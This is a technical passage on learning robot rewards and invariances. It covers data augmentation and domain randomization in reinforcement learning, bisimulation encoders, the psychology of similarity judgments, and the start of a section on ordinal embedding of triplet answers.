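Altered images are harder to use with some algorithms, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO learns from actions that a slightly older version of the policy chose. To correct for the difference, it multiplies each action's estimated advantage by π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. RAD uses the altered image only in the numerator. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu,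 Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) shows that this distorts the estimate. Before any update the two policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1. But if the policy goes right with probability 0.8 on the original image and 0.2 on a grayscale copy, the ratio is 0.25.

Their method, DrAC, computes the usual PPO objective on the original images and adds two penalties. One is for the policy π and one for the *value function* V, which estimates the future reward from a state:

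$$G_\pi = \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(a|s)\,\|\,\pi(a|f(s,\nu))\big], \qquad G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s,\nu))\big)^2$$

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy gives every action the same probability on both images. In the grayscale example, if going left is the only other action, the divergence is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4 ≈ 0.83. The constant α_r sets how heavily the loss penalizes disagreement. A designer could train a reward model with a similar penalty, α(R(ξ) − R(g(ξ)))². For a red box repainted blue, this penalty is α·w_red², which pushes the weight on red toward zero.

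Raileanu and colleagues tested DrAC on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were tested on levels drawn from the full range. With plain PPO's average test score set to 100, RAD scored 131 and DrAC 138, each using the best alteration for each game. DrAC scored only 103 when the alteration was picked at random each time. In three games with grayscale and random convolution, RAD did much worse than plain PPO, while DrAC matched or beat it.

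The best alteration was hard to guess. Ninja and Jumper look like similar games, but color jitter worked best on one and random convolution on the other. The researchers therefore had an algorithm choose the alteration during training based on the agent's recent scores, which gave a test score of 140. This method depends on a trustworthy reward. If the scores came from a reward model that had learned to give red boxes higher scores, the algorithm would tend to reject alterations that hide the color.

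The penalties reduce a policy's sensitivity to a change but don't eliminate it. Raileanu and colleagues swapped the background of a scene and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed, using a divergence that is zero for identical policies. The divergence was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for DrAC with automatic choice of augmentation.

### Randomizing the simulator

*Domain randomization* means training in a simulator whose settings are drawn at random, so that the policy works across all of them. If λ is the list of settings, P their distribution and e_λ the simulator with those settings, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

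$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\, e_\lambda}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\right]$$

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the idea to train a detector that finds an object on a table. They randomized the textures of every surface, the lights, the camera's position, the image noise, and the number and shape of other objects in the scene. The textures were unrealistic random colors, gradients and checker patterns. They reasoned that with enough variation in training, the network would handle the real world as one more variation. Trained only on simulated images, the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A robot using it picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter.

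Some variations mattered more than others. In a test with 10,000 training images, the detector performed much worse when trained with fewer than 1,000 textures. When the researchers left the other objects out of training, the error in scenes with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Leaving out the image noise made almost no difference.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains when domain randomization produces an invariance. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and on properties e that the designer treats as irrelevant, such as its texture. Training minimizes the average loss over random x and e. If the correct answer y does not depend on e, the network learns to ignore e.

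### When the physics changes too

*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) defines augmentation as changes made after the camera image is produced. These changes alter the image from one recorded step but not the action, its reward or what happened next. Randomization can also change friction, mass or motor delay, in which case the same action has a different result and the best action may differ too.

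Suppose a robot slides cups along counters that look alike. Half the counters are polished and need a push of 2 units, and the rest are rough and need 4. The reward for a push p is −(p − needed push)². A policy that sees only the current image does best by pushing with 3 units every time, which earns −1 per push, or −10 over ten pushes on the same counter. A policy with memory can push with 3 units once, see where the cup stops, and push correctly from then on, earning −1 in total. A DrAC-style penalty that made the policy act the same on both kinds of counter would rule out this better solution. For this reason, designers often use *recurrent* networks, which carry information from one step to the next, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes.

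Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used such a network at OpenAI. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy learned to carry out the turns with a five-fingered hand. The team had previously spent months tuning the randomization ranges by hand. Their new method, automatic domain randomization, sets the ranges during training.

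Each setting λᵢ has a lower limit φᵢᴸ and an upper limit φᵢᴴ, and the simulator draws the setting uniformly between them. At the start both limits equal a value measured on the real robot, so there is no randomness. In half of the runs, the algorithm fixes one randomly chosen setting at one of its limits, draws the rest as usual, and counts how many goals the hand achieves. After 240 such runs at a given limit, it averages the counts. If the average is at least 20, the algorithm moves that limit outward by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the limit inward. Akkaya and colleagues measure the total amount of randomness by the entropy per setting:

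$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\big(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\big)$$

where d is the number of settings. For the hand-tuned ranges the entropy was at most −0.569, which corresponds to a typical width of e^−0.569 ≈ 0.57. For the best policy it was 0.479, a typical width of about 1.61. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s² and the cube's edge between 4.9 and 6.6 cm.

The researchers compared policies on the cube and on a simpler task, turning a block to a requested orientation. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand and ended a run after 50 successful moves. Solving a fully scrambled cube took 43 moves.

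| Policy | Block, simulation (mean successes) | Block, real hand | Cube, real hand | Full scramble solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, about two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, longer and at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 20% |

The hand-tuned policy performed very well in simulation but failed on the physical robot hand. The 20% success rate on the full scramble represents two successes in ten runs, all with sensors inside the cube reporting the angles of its faces. When cameras also had to estimate those angles, the policy never completed the full scramble. Training for the cube took roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

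The cube results also show how poorly training in an unvaried simulator can transfer to real images. Without randomization, the vision network's error in judging the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomization, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

Akkaya and colleagues checked whether the policy used its memory as intended. In simulation, the time it needed to flip the cube fell by 1.6 seconds over a run, to about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory mid-run, it slowed down and then recovered. A small network given only the policy's memory could predict with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but did little better than chance on the cube's weight. The policy therefore estimated the cube's size and adapted to it, rather than being invariant to the physics.

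The algorithm chooses how far each setting varies, but people still have to list the settings. The algorithm can't randomize an effect that the simulator leaves out. To cover some of those effects, the team used networks with random weights to disturb the hand's movements and push on the cube.

### Editing recorded demonstrations

Designers can now use generative image and video models to vary recordings of real robots in a similar way. *ReShoot* (2026) applies domain randomization to recorded demonstrations, using a generative model instead of the renderer that Tobin and colleagues used. It makes the new video follow the recorded motion and keeps the recorded actions as labels, whereas some other methods generate a video first and then infer the actions. An older system, MimicGen, adapts a demonstration to new object positions, so it has to execute the new motion to obtain images.

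Such systems differ in what they treat as irrelevant. *Augmentron* (2026) preserves the robot and the task objects and changes the surroundings consistently over time and across camera views. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) generates five synthetic variants for 100 recorded demonstrations of a robot putting an apple in a bowl, varying the table, the lighting, the background, and the colors of the apple and the bowl. *CRAFT* (2026) also varies object colors, lighting and backgrounds, using a language model to describe the new backgrounds. It can also replace the robot with a different one. This changes the correct motor commands, so it adapts the demonstration to the new robot and replays it in simulation. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) changes only the lighting.

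In a test of *Augmentron*, replacing half of a real dataset with edited data improved performance on every task under all three visual conditions. Because the edited data replaced real demonstrations instead of adding to them, the gain must come more from variety than from quantity. Speed had been an obstacle because earlier tools processed each frame separately. *Augmentron* processes a four-camera recording in 0.93 times its length, while RoboEngine, an earlier tool, takes 16.28 times its length. For a ten-minute recording, that is about nine minutes instead of two hours and 43 minutes.

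### When the designer rules out too much

Suppose a robot must take a cup to one of two counters. Only the color of a lamp in the image shows which one, green for left and red for right. The reward is 1 for the correct counter and 0 for the other. On the original images, the robot can learn that Q(green, left) = 1 and Q(green, right) = 0, and the reverse for red.

Now the designer adds color jitter that can turn any hue into any other. A yellow lamp in the altered data was originally green half the time and red half the time. The prediction with the smallest squared error for going left is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and it is also 0.5 for going right. The same holds for every hue, including green and red. The labels are still correct, but the images no longer contain the information needed to predict them, so the trained robot succeeds half the time.

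A narrower jitter can be safe. On the color wheel, red lies at 0° and green at 120°. If the hue shifts by up to 60° either way, the ranges of altered reds and greens meet but don't overlap, so the network can still separate them. With shifts of up to 90°, a third of the altered images could have come from either color. The robot can only guess on that third, so its best possible success rate over all the altered images falls to 83%. Shifts of up to 180° remove the cue entirely.

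DrAC is less exposed because its main objective still uses the original images. The reward trains the policy to distinguish red from green, but the penalty discourages this, so the outcome depends on the penalty's weight, α_r.

In Laskin and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the choice of augmentation could raise or lower the score substantially. In the Procgen game BigFish, with 200 training levels, PPO scored 4.3 without augmentation, 6.7 with random cropping and 1.5 with color jitter. Grayscale (2.1) and rotation (1.5) also lowered the score. Loss of useful color information could explain the drops with color jitter and grayscale, but not the drop with rotation. In Jumper, with 100 training levels, color jitter raised the score from 5.2 to 6.1.

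Losing a cue like the lamp lowers the score, so a designer can notice it. The damage is harder to notice when the reward leaves out something a user cares about. Tobin and colleagues gave every object a random texture, so their detector could rely only on the target's shape and size. This helped it find objects that lay close to others of the same color, but it would be useless to someone who asks for the red one of two cones that differ only in color. No test in the study could have revealed this, because none required finding an object by its color.

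Automatic randomization has the same problem. It stops widening a range when performance falls, so it would protect the lamp. But if the performance measure counts any delivered mug as a success, automatic randomization will widen the range of mug materials as far as it can, and a user who wants a ceramic mug may get a glass one. Preference queries can't correct this later if the encoder has already learned to discard information about the material. Peng and colleagues addressed this by letting the user choose which concepts to vary.

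### Altering only what does not matter

Altering the whole image can also accidentally destroy relevant details, for example when a crop cuts off the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason strong alterations often slow training and make it unstable, even though they could help in new environments. Several methods therefore try to restrict these alterations.

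One solution is to keep strong alterations away from the policy. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes SODA, which blends other images into the observation but uses the blended images only to train the encoder, in a side task separate from policy learning. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reviews another method, which first trains an expert with weak alterations, then trains a second network to copy the expert's behavior from strongly altered images.

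A person can also mark the relevant regions of an image. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies several alterations to the rest of the image and penalizes the network if its output changes. This lets someone who may know what the user wants decide what is relevant, but only by region. With large and small boxes of different colors, for example, marking a region cannot separate the box, which is relevant, from its color, which is not, because both occupy the same pixels.

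In *Don't Touch What Matters*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022) automatically find which image regions to preserve. Their method perturbs parts of the image and computes a *Lipschitz constant* for each, which measures how strongly the network's output responds relative to the size of the change. It then alters only the pixels with small constants. The method beat the best earlier methods on three sets of control tasks.

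That measure shows what the network currently relies on, which may not be what the task requires. When training goes well with a correct reward, the two should become more similar. But a reward model that has learned to rely on color responds strongly to color, so the method would protect that spurious cue and alter the rest of the image.

### Deriving the invariance from the reward

*Bisimulation* takes the decision about relevance out of the designer's hands and bases it on rewards and on what happens next. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. Clouds in the sky, for example, make no difference to either for a self-driving car. Exact equality is too strict for continuous states, where tiny differences are everywhere, so researchers use a distance instead:

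$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)\big| + c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot|s_i,a),\, P(\cdot|s_j,a);\, d\big)\Big]$$

P gives the probabilities of the next state, and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W₁ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total effort needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance d between the two states. The definition is recursive, so a difference that only affects reward many steps later still counts.

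Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder so that distances between its outputs match a distance of this kind. For two stored steps with encodings zᵢ and zⱼ, the loss is

$$\Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot|z_i,a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot|z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

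Here P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next encoding, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for the model's Gaussian predictions. Suppose a robot carries a closed cup that is either full or empty. In the next step it will deliver the cup, for a reward of 1 if full and 0 if empty, after which nothing differs. At delivery the two states should be 1 apart. One step earlier the rewards are equal, so with γ = 0.9 the states should be 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 apart. If two states differ only in the position of an apple that affects neither rewards nor movements, their distance is 0 and the encoder can drop its position.

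Zhang and colleagues played natural videos behind simulated robots and found their encoder much more robust than encoders trained to reconstruct the image. In a simulated highway task, it learned to ignore clouds, weather and time of day without anyone having to list these as irrelevant.

However, the method requires a known reward, which is what reward learning is meant to find. A learner could use its current estimate of the reward, but the encoder would then inherit the estimate's mistakes. For example, a reward with weights (0, 1) fits the original comparisons of boxes perfectly but depends only on color. If each choice of a box ends the episode, this reward puts a large red box at distance 0 from a small red box and at distance 1 from a large blue box. The encoder would learn to discard size, the one feature the person cared about.

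*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) likewise concludes that bisimulation is suitable when the reward is known, but less so when the later task is unknown or may change. Its experiments weaken the claim that such encoders ignore noise. In a simulated maze with five extra inputs of pure noise, the learned representation could pick up noise that was correlated over time, because the model that predicts the next encoding also learned to predict the noise.

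*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) leaves the reward out of the calculation. Its *action-bisimulation* encoder keeps what the agent can influence, now or later, and can be trained on stored data before any task exists. This makes the encoder reusable, but it can miss features that matter to the reward and that the agent can't influence. For example, a robot can't change the time of day, but a person may want coffee in the morning and tea in the evening.

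## What a similarity judgment says about the features people use

Bisimulation derives similarity from a known reward, whereas a learner uses similarity judgments to find out about an unknown one. A person watches three trips with the coffee cup and says which two are most alike. The learner tries to infer from many such answers which features the person's reward depends on.

A *similarity query* asks a person which two of three items are most alike, or which of two items is closer to a third. A *triplet* records an answer as an inequality between two distances. If the person says that A and B are the most alike of trips A, B and C, the learner stores two triplets, d(A, B) < d(A, C) and d(A, B) < d(B, C).

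Getting from these inequalities to a reward takes four assumptions:

1. People represent behavior by a set of features.
2. They call two behaviors alike when the values of those features are close.
3. The same features determine how good they find a behavior.
4. The weight of each feature holds steady from one question to the next.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, a short inequality shows why these would be worth having:

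$$|R(a) - R(b)| = |w^\top(\phi(a) - \phi(b))| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \phi(a) - \phi(b) \rVert$$

Two trips that are close in the person's features also have similar rewards, whether the person wants the cup low or high. An encoder that puts trips close together when people call them similar could therefore work for both preferences. But philosophers and psychologists have disputed all four assumptions, and some of their objections are good.

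### Whether the features come before the comparison

*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) proposes that a person comparing two things draws a short list of relevant features from everything they know about them. Tversky tested part of this theory with 12 vehicles, including a bus and a sled. One group of 40 students had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its features, and another group of 48 rated how similar the vehicles in each pair were. Tversky scored each pair by its shared and unshared features, weighted by how many students had listed each one. The scores correlated 0.87 with the ratings, so the features one group listed largely predicted the other group's judgments.

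He also noted that people may often mention a feature because it is easy to name, even if it has little effect on similarity, and may rarely mention a feature that has a large effect because it is hard to name. When he estimated each feature's importance from the similarity ratings, the correlation rose to 0.94. Some of that rise must come from fitting the model to the data it was predicting, but the rise is still a reason to ask people for similarity judgments as well as lists.

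Shanon (1988), in *On the similarity of features*, objected that people pick out features by judging similarity, so the features can't exist before the judgment. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, retell his example of a newborn whose aunts each see a different ancestor in the baby's face.

Medin and colleagues found the same effect with drawings. One showed a comb-like shape whose last protrusion could be seen as a prong or as part of the base. People tended to describe it as having three prongs when it appeared beside a shape with three clear prongs, and four when it appeared beside a shape with four. Across 17 ambiguous drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions per drawing matched the neighboring shape and 4.86 conflicted with it.

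The effect depended on the ambiguity. For four drawings with clear features, people mostly mentioned what set the drawing apart from its neighbor. A cup's height above the table is more like those clear features, since it is the same whichever trip the person watches next. Social qualities of a movement may be more like the ambiguous prong. A pause beside a person could look polite after a rushed trip and hesitant after a smooth one, and an encoder that processes one trip at a time could not reproduce both impressions.

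### Alike in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that calling two things similar conveys almost no information. One argument in his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*; Goodman, 2020) treats belonging to any group of things as a property. In a world of three cups, any two then share exactly two properties: belonging to the pair they form and belonging to the set of all three. In a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Every pair is therefore equally similar by this count, and differences appear only once someone decides which properties matter.

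Which features count toward similarity depends on who is comparing and why. Goodman observes that at an airport check-in counter, a bystander may notice the shape and color of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners care about where they are going. Saying in what respect two bags are alike removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary, because two bags that are similar in weight are just bags that weigh about the same.

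Similarity queries are awkward for a reward learner if they have to name the feature being compared ("alike in distance from the laptop"), because whoever writes them must already have the list of features that the queries were supposed to replace.

Medin and colleagues accept that things are similar only in some respect, but argue that the process of comparing them determines that respect in a systematic way. They add that most judgments combine several properties, and that how people combine them is worth studying. They also review a 1982 finding by Lawrence Barsalou that people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the context was pets than when they had no context. The context gave people a purpose, and they worked out the relevant properties themselves. A robot could likewise ask which trips are most alike as ways of carrying coffee, without mentioning laptops or height.

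When a question doesn't specify a kind of similarity, people differ in which kind they use. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser et al., 2025) used a set of word comparisons in which 1,322 people judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, without being told what kind of closeness was meant. Most people put "cat" closer to "meow" than to "rat", although a cat and a rat have more properties in common. On average, a person's choice agreed with the majority 82% of the time, where the minimum possible is 50%. That is substantial agreement for such a vague question.

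Another objection concerns distance. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, but 66 of 69 students preferred to say "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only three preferred the reverse. When Tversky had two groups of 77 students rate the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, the ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. He explained this with a formula in which A and B are the sets of features of a and b, and f measures how much a set of features counts:

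$$S(a, b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

If people focus on the subject of the sentence, its unshared features count for more, so α is larger than β. Suppose the shared features have a measure of 4, North Korea's own features 2 and China's own features 5, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 1.6 − 1 = 1.4, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 4 − 0.4 = −0.4. Distances between points in space cannot reproduce this difference, because they are the same in both directions.

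This objection only slightly weakens the case for similarity queries. In Tversky's own account, α and β should be equal when the question has no direction, as in "which two of these are most alike?" The asymmetry has also been hard to replicate. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, found no reliable asymmetry in ratings of a more varied set of items. When they tried several kinds of comparison, some measures showed an asymmetry, but similarity ratings again did not.

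### Why learners ask for comparisons instead of ratings

If a robot asks people to rate the similarity of two trips from 1 to 9, the ratings are hard to compare, though they would seem to provide more information than a choice. Linhardt and colleagues point out that people use the scale differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 7. The same person may also give a moderately similar pair a 7 among very dissimilar pairs and a 3 among very similar ones.

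Medin and colleagues showed the shift in an experiment with 63 students and 38 sets of three words or phrases. When students saw "black" and "white" alone, they rated their similarity 2.2 on average. When "red" was also on the screen, the rating rose to 4.0. The rating of "black" and "red" rose less, from 4.2 to 4.9. A learner that treated ratings as distances would conclude that black and white had moved much closer together, but one that used only the order of the ratings would infer no change, because black was rated more similar to red than to white both times.

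The order reversed in only four of the 38 sets. In one, students rated "sunrise" closer to "sunbeam" than to "sunset" when they judged the pairs separately (5.2 against 4.6), but closer to "sunset" when they saw all three words (6.4 against 5.7). A relative question thus captures the more stable part of the judgment but does not measure how much closer one pair is than another. Ordinal embedding algorithms try to recover that information from many answers.

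Relative similarity judgments can be inconsistent too. In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) found reliable cases in which people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. Distances between points in a space cannot reproduce this cycle, because they would have to satisfy d(T, A) < d(T, B) < d(T, C) < d(T, A), where T is the target.

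### Alike and equally good

The assumption that similarity and reward depend on the same features has the least support from this literature, because these experiments measured similarity and sorting, not how good people found anything. Goodman gives an example in which similarity and reward depend on different features. One glass contains water, another contains colorless hydrochloric acid, and the third contains water with red vegetable dye. The water and the acid look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the water with the dyed water. Similarity judgments based on appearance would teach a learner about color, which doesn't matter here, and nothing about what is safe to drink.

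Telling people the purpose should help if they know what is in the glasses. Goodman also doubted that laboratory judgments of similarity carry over to ordinary life, since nobody can say which ordinary conditions they should match. He thought such experiments create a measure of similarity more than they reflect one. People who compare clips of a robot on a screen may likewise attend to different things than people who share a kitchen with it. Argument can't settle whether the features carry over, but the user study of the *SIRL* method, in which people's similarity answers shaped the features of a reward, is a more direct test.

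Whether two trips are alike and whether they are equally good are different questions, even if people use the same features to answer both. For example, two numbers could describe each trip, how near the cup comes to the laptop and how far the cup tilts, and the reward could be the negative of their sum.

| Trip | Features (nearness, tilt) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Upright, but over the laptop | (1, 0) | −1 |
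| Clear of the laptop, but tilted | (0, 1) | −1 |

The two bad trips are equally bad, so a tie label would be correct for them. They are also the least similar pair of the three, with a squared distance of 2 between them, while the careful trip is at a squared distance of 1 from each. Someone asked for the two most similar trips should pair the careful one with one of the bad ones.

Suppose the learner confuses the questions and trains its encoder to put the two bad trips at the same point. The next user has no laptop on the table and cares only about tilt, so the trip with the upright cup has reward 0 and the trip with the tilted cup has reward −1. Any reward computed from the merged representation will be the same for both trips. Bisimulation has the same limitation by design.

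The opposite inference, from similar trips to similar rewards, can also fail. If coffee spills at a tilt of 30°, a trip that reaches 29° is nearly identical to one that reaches 31° but much better. The inequality at the start of this section doesn't apply here because it holds for weighted sums, and a reward with a sharp threshold is not a weighted sum of the tilt.

### When the weights move

Suppose three trips differ in cup height and in distance from the laptop, both measured from trip A in units of 10 cm. Trip A is at (0, 0). In trip B the cup is 10 cm higher, at (1, 0), and in trip C it is 12 cm farther from the laptop, at (0, 1.2). The squared distances between the trips depend on how much each feature counts.

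| Pair | Equal weights | Half weight on laptop distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| B and C | 2.44 | 1.72 |

A and B are the most alike when height and laptop distance have equal weight, but A and C are the most alike when laptop distance has half the weight of height. Only the weights differ between the two columns. The answer changes once the weight on laptop distance falls below 1/1.44, or about 69%, of the weight on height. A learner that receives one answer from each column has to satisfy both d(A, B) < d(A, C) and d(A, C) < d(A, B), which is impossible for any fixed placement of the trips.

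People's weights do move. Tversky asked two groups of 35 students which country was most similar to Austria and changed only one of the options:

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

With Poland on the list, the natural division in 1977 was between communist and other countries, which put Austria with Sweden. Replacing Poland with Norway made the natural division geographical, which put Austria with Hungary. Tversky claimed that people give more weight to features that help them sort the items they are comparing. Austria is a striking case, and the average shift over all 20 such sets was 9 percentage points. These were relative judgments, so asking for choices instead of ratings doesn't remove the dependence on the list.

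In a similarity query about trips, the third trip has the same role as Poland or Norway. Tversky's claim also implies that a feature shared by every item on display carries no weight. If the cup stays upright in every trip, the answers won't show whether the person cares about tilt.

The wording of the question also affects people's judgments. Of the students asked which pair was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. Of those asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. Tversky's explanation is that people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference, and that the students knew many shared and many unshared features of the two Germanys. So asking which two of three items are most alike may not give the same answer as asking which is the odd one out, although the two questions are equivalent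 if similarity is treated as distance between points in space.

The best reply to all this is that the weights may move while the features stay put. Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, showed this with 16 semicircles that came in four sizes, each with a line drawn at one of four angles. One group of students had to identify each figure, and Nosofsky used their mix-ups to place the figures on a map with two dimensions, size and angle. Other groups learned to sort the same figures into two categories. To predict their sorting, he kept the map and let the weight w on angle vary:

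$$d_{ij}^2 = w\,(x_{i1} - x_{j1})^2 + (1 - w)\,(x_{i2} - x_{j2})^2, \qquad s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}^2}$$

Here x₁ and x₂ are a figure's positions on angle and size, s is the similarity of two figures, and c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The model assigns a figure to a category according to its total similarity to the examples of that category, and allows for a general bias toward one answer.

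The fitted weight on angle was 0.10 for students who sorted by size and 0.98 for students who sorted by angle. At 0.10, a difference in angle had to be three times as large as a difference in size to count equally. One new figure belonged with the low angles but closely resembled an example from the other category. The model predicted that students would put it with the low angles 18% of the time with equal weights and 56% of the time with the fitted weight. Students did so 57% of the time. In all four sorting tasks, the model accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the answers.

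A map made from one group's mistakes thus predicted what other groups did in different tasks, once the weights were free to change. Reward learning aims for the same split, with stable features in the encoder and changeable weights on top. However, the experiment was an easy case because the figures varied in only two ways, feedback taught the students which one mattered, and the analysis left out poor performers, including 42 of the 83 students who sorted by angle. Nosofsky's earlier study, in 1986, trained only two people, for more than 12,000 trials each.

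A learner can keep any single context from dominating by giving every query the same stated purpose and varying the third item widely. It can also take the context as an input, as *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) does for photographs. In one example, the images are a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out because the other two show vehicles. Given a picture of a deer as context, people choose the canoe.

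Their model starts from the embeddings of an existing vision network, adjusts them with one learned transformation, and scores the similarity of images i and j in the context c as

$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{x}_i^\top A_c\, \tilde{x}_j, \qquad A_c = B_c^\top B_c$$

where x̃ is an adjusted embedding and a small network computes the matrix B_c from the context image. A_c plays the part of Nosofsky's weights, except that it can stress any direction in the embedding space and not only named dimensions such as size. The probability that an image is the odd one out is proportional to the exponential of the similarity between the other two.

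The data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a query photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets, each made up of the two chosen photographs and one of the six rejected ones. The rejected photograph counts as the odd one out, and the query serves as the context. They trained on about a million trials and tested on 125,710. They compared each vision network unchanged, with only the learned transformation, and with both the transformation and the context. The networks labeled "aligned" in the table had already been trained to match human similarity judgments. Guessing would score 33.3%.

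| Vision network | Unchanged | Transformation only | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added 6.7 to 10 percentage points over the transformation alone, and it helped the aligned networks about as much as the others. So a fixed notion of similarity doesn't fully account for these choices, even after training on human judgments.

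It is less clear that the missing part is a shift in weights. Nobody in the original experiment answered an odd-one-out question, and only one person judged each display. The way the triplets were built could also produce a gain by itself. Suppose that photographs differ on a single feature, that the query is at 0, and that three of the others are at −1, 1 and 1.5. A person with fixed weights picks −1 and 1 as most like the query, so 1.5 becomes the odd one out in the triplet. A model that isn't given the query finds 1 and 1.5 closest together and picks −1. A model that is given the query can get the answer right by checking which photographs are near it. The context model can learn to do this because B_c can contain a copy of the query's embedding, which makes the score high when both images resemble the query. The same explanation fits the deer example, since a dog and a horse are both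 closer to a deer than a canoe is. Born and colleagues did not compare the context model with one that is given the query but keeps its weights fixed, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

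## How ordinal embedding turns triplet answers into distances

A triplet records only which of two distances is smaller, whereas a reward model needs coordinates to compute with. *Ordinal embedding* supplies them by placing the items as points in space so that the distances between the points agree with the answers. Given n items, a dimension d, and a list of triplets (i, j, k), each recording an answer that item i is closer to item j than to item k, the task is to find points x₁, …, xₙ in d dimensions such that

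$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert < \lVert x_i - x_k \rVert \quad \text{for as many triplets as possible}$$

Item i is the *anchor* of the triplet. According to Arias-Castro's *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015), Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal developed early methods for ordinal embedding in the 1960s, under the name non-metric multidimensional scaling.

People often disagree about the same triplet. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, paid online workers to compare letters of the alphabet, neckties and floor tiles. On a random triplet, two workers agreed 58% of the time for letters, 65% for tiles and 68% for ties, compared with 50% if they had answered at random. If the majority were equally large on every question, 58% agreement would mean that 70% of people gave the majority answer and 30% the other. No placement of the items can satisfy both groups,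 so most methods calculate the probability of each answer from the items' positions and look for the positions that make the recorded answers most probable.

### From positions to probabilities

Write δ_ij for the squared distance ‖x_i − x_j‖². The *crowd kernel* model of Tamuz and colleagues gives the answer "i is closer to j than to k" the probability

$$p_{ijk} = \frac{\mu + \delta_{ik}}{2\mu + \delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik}}$$

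If μ were zero, the probability would depend only on the ratio of the two squared distances, as human perception often depends on ratios. Rescaling the whole map would then change no probability, so the fitting procedure could drift toward tiny or enormous maps. The small constant μ prevents this and leaves every answer at least slightly uncertain, even when i and j are at the same point. Tamuz and colleagues also keep every item at distance 1 from the origin.

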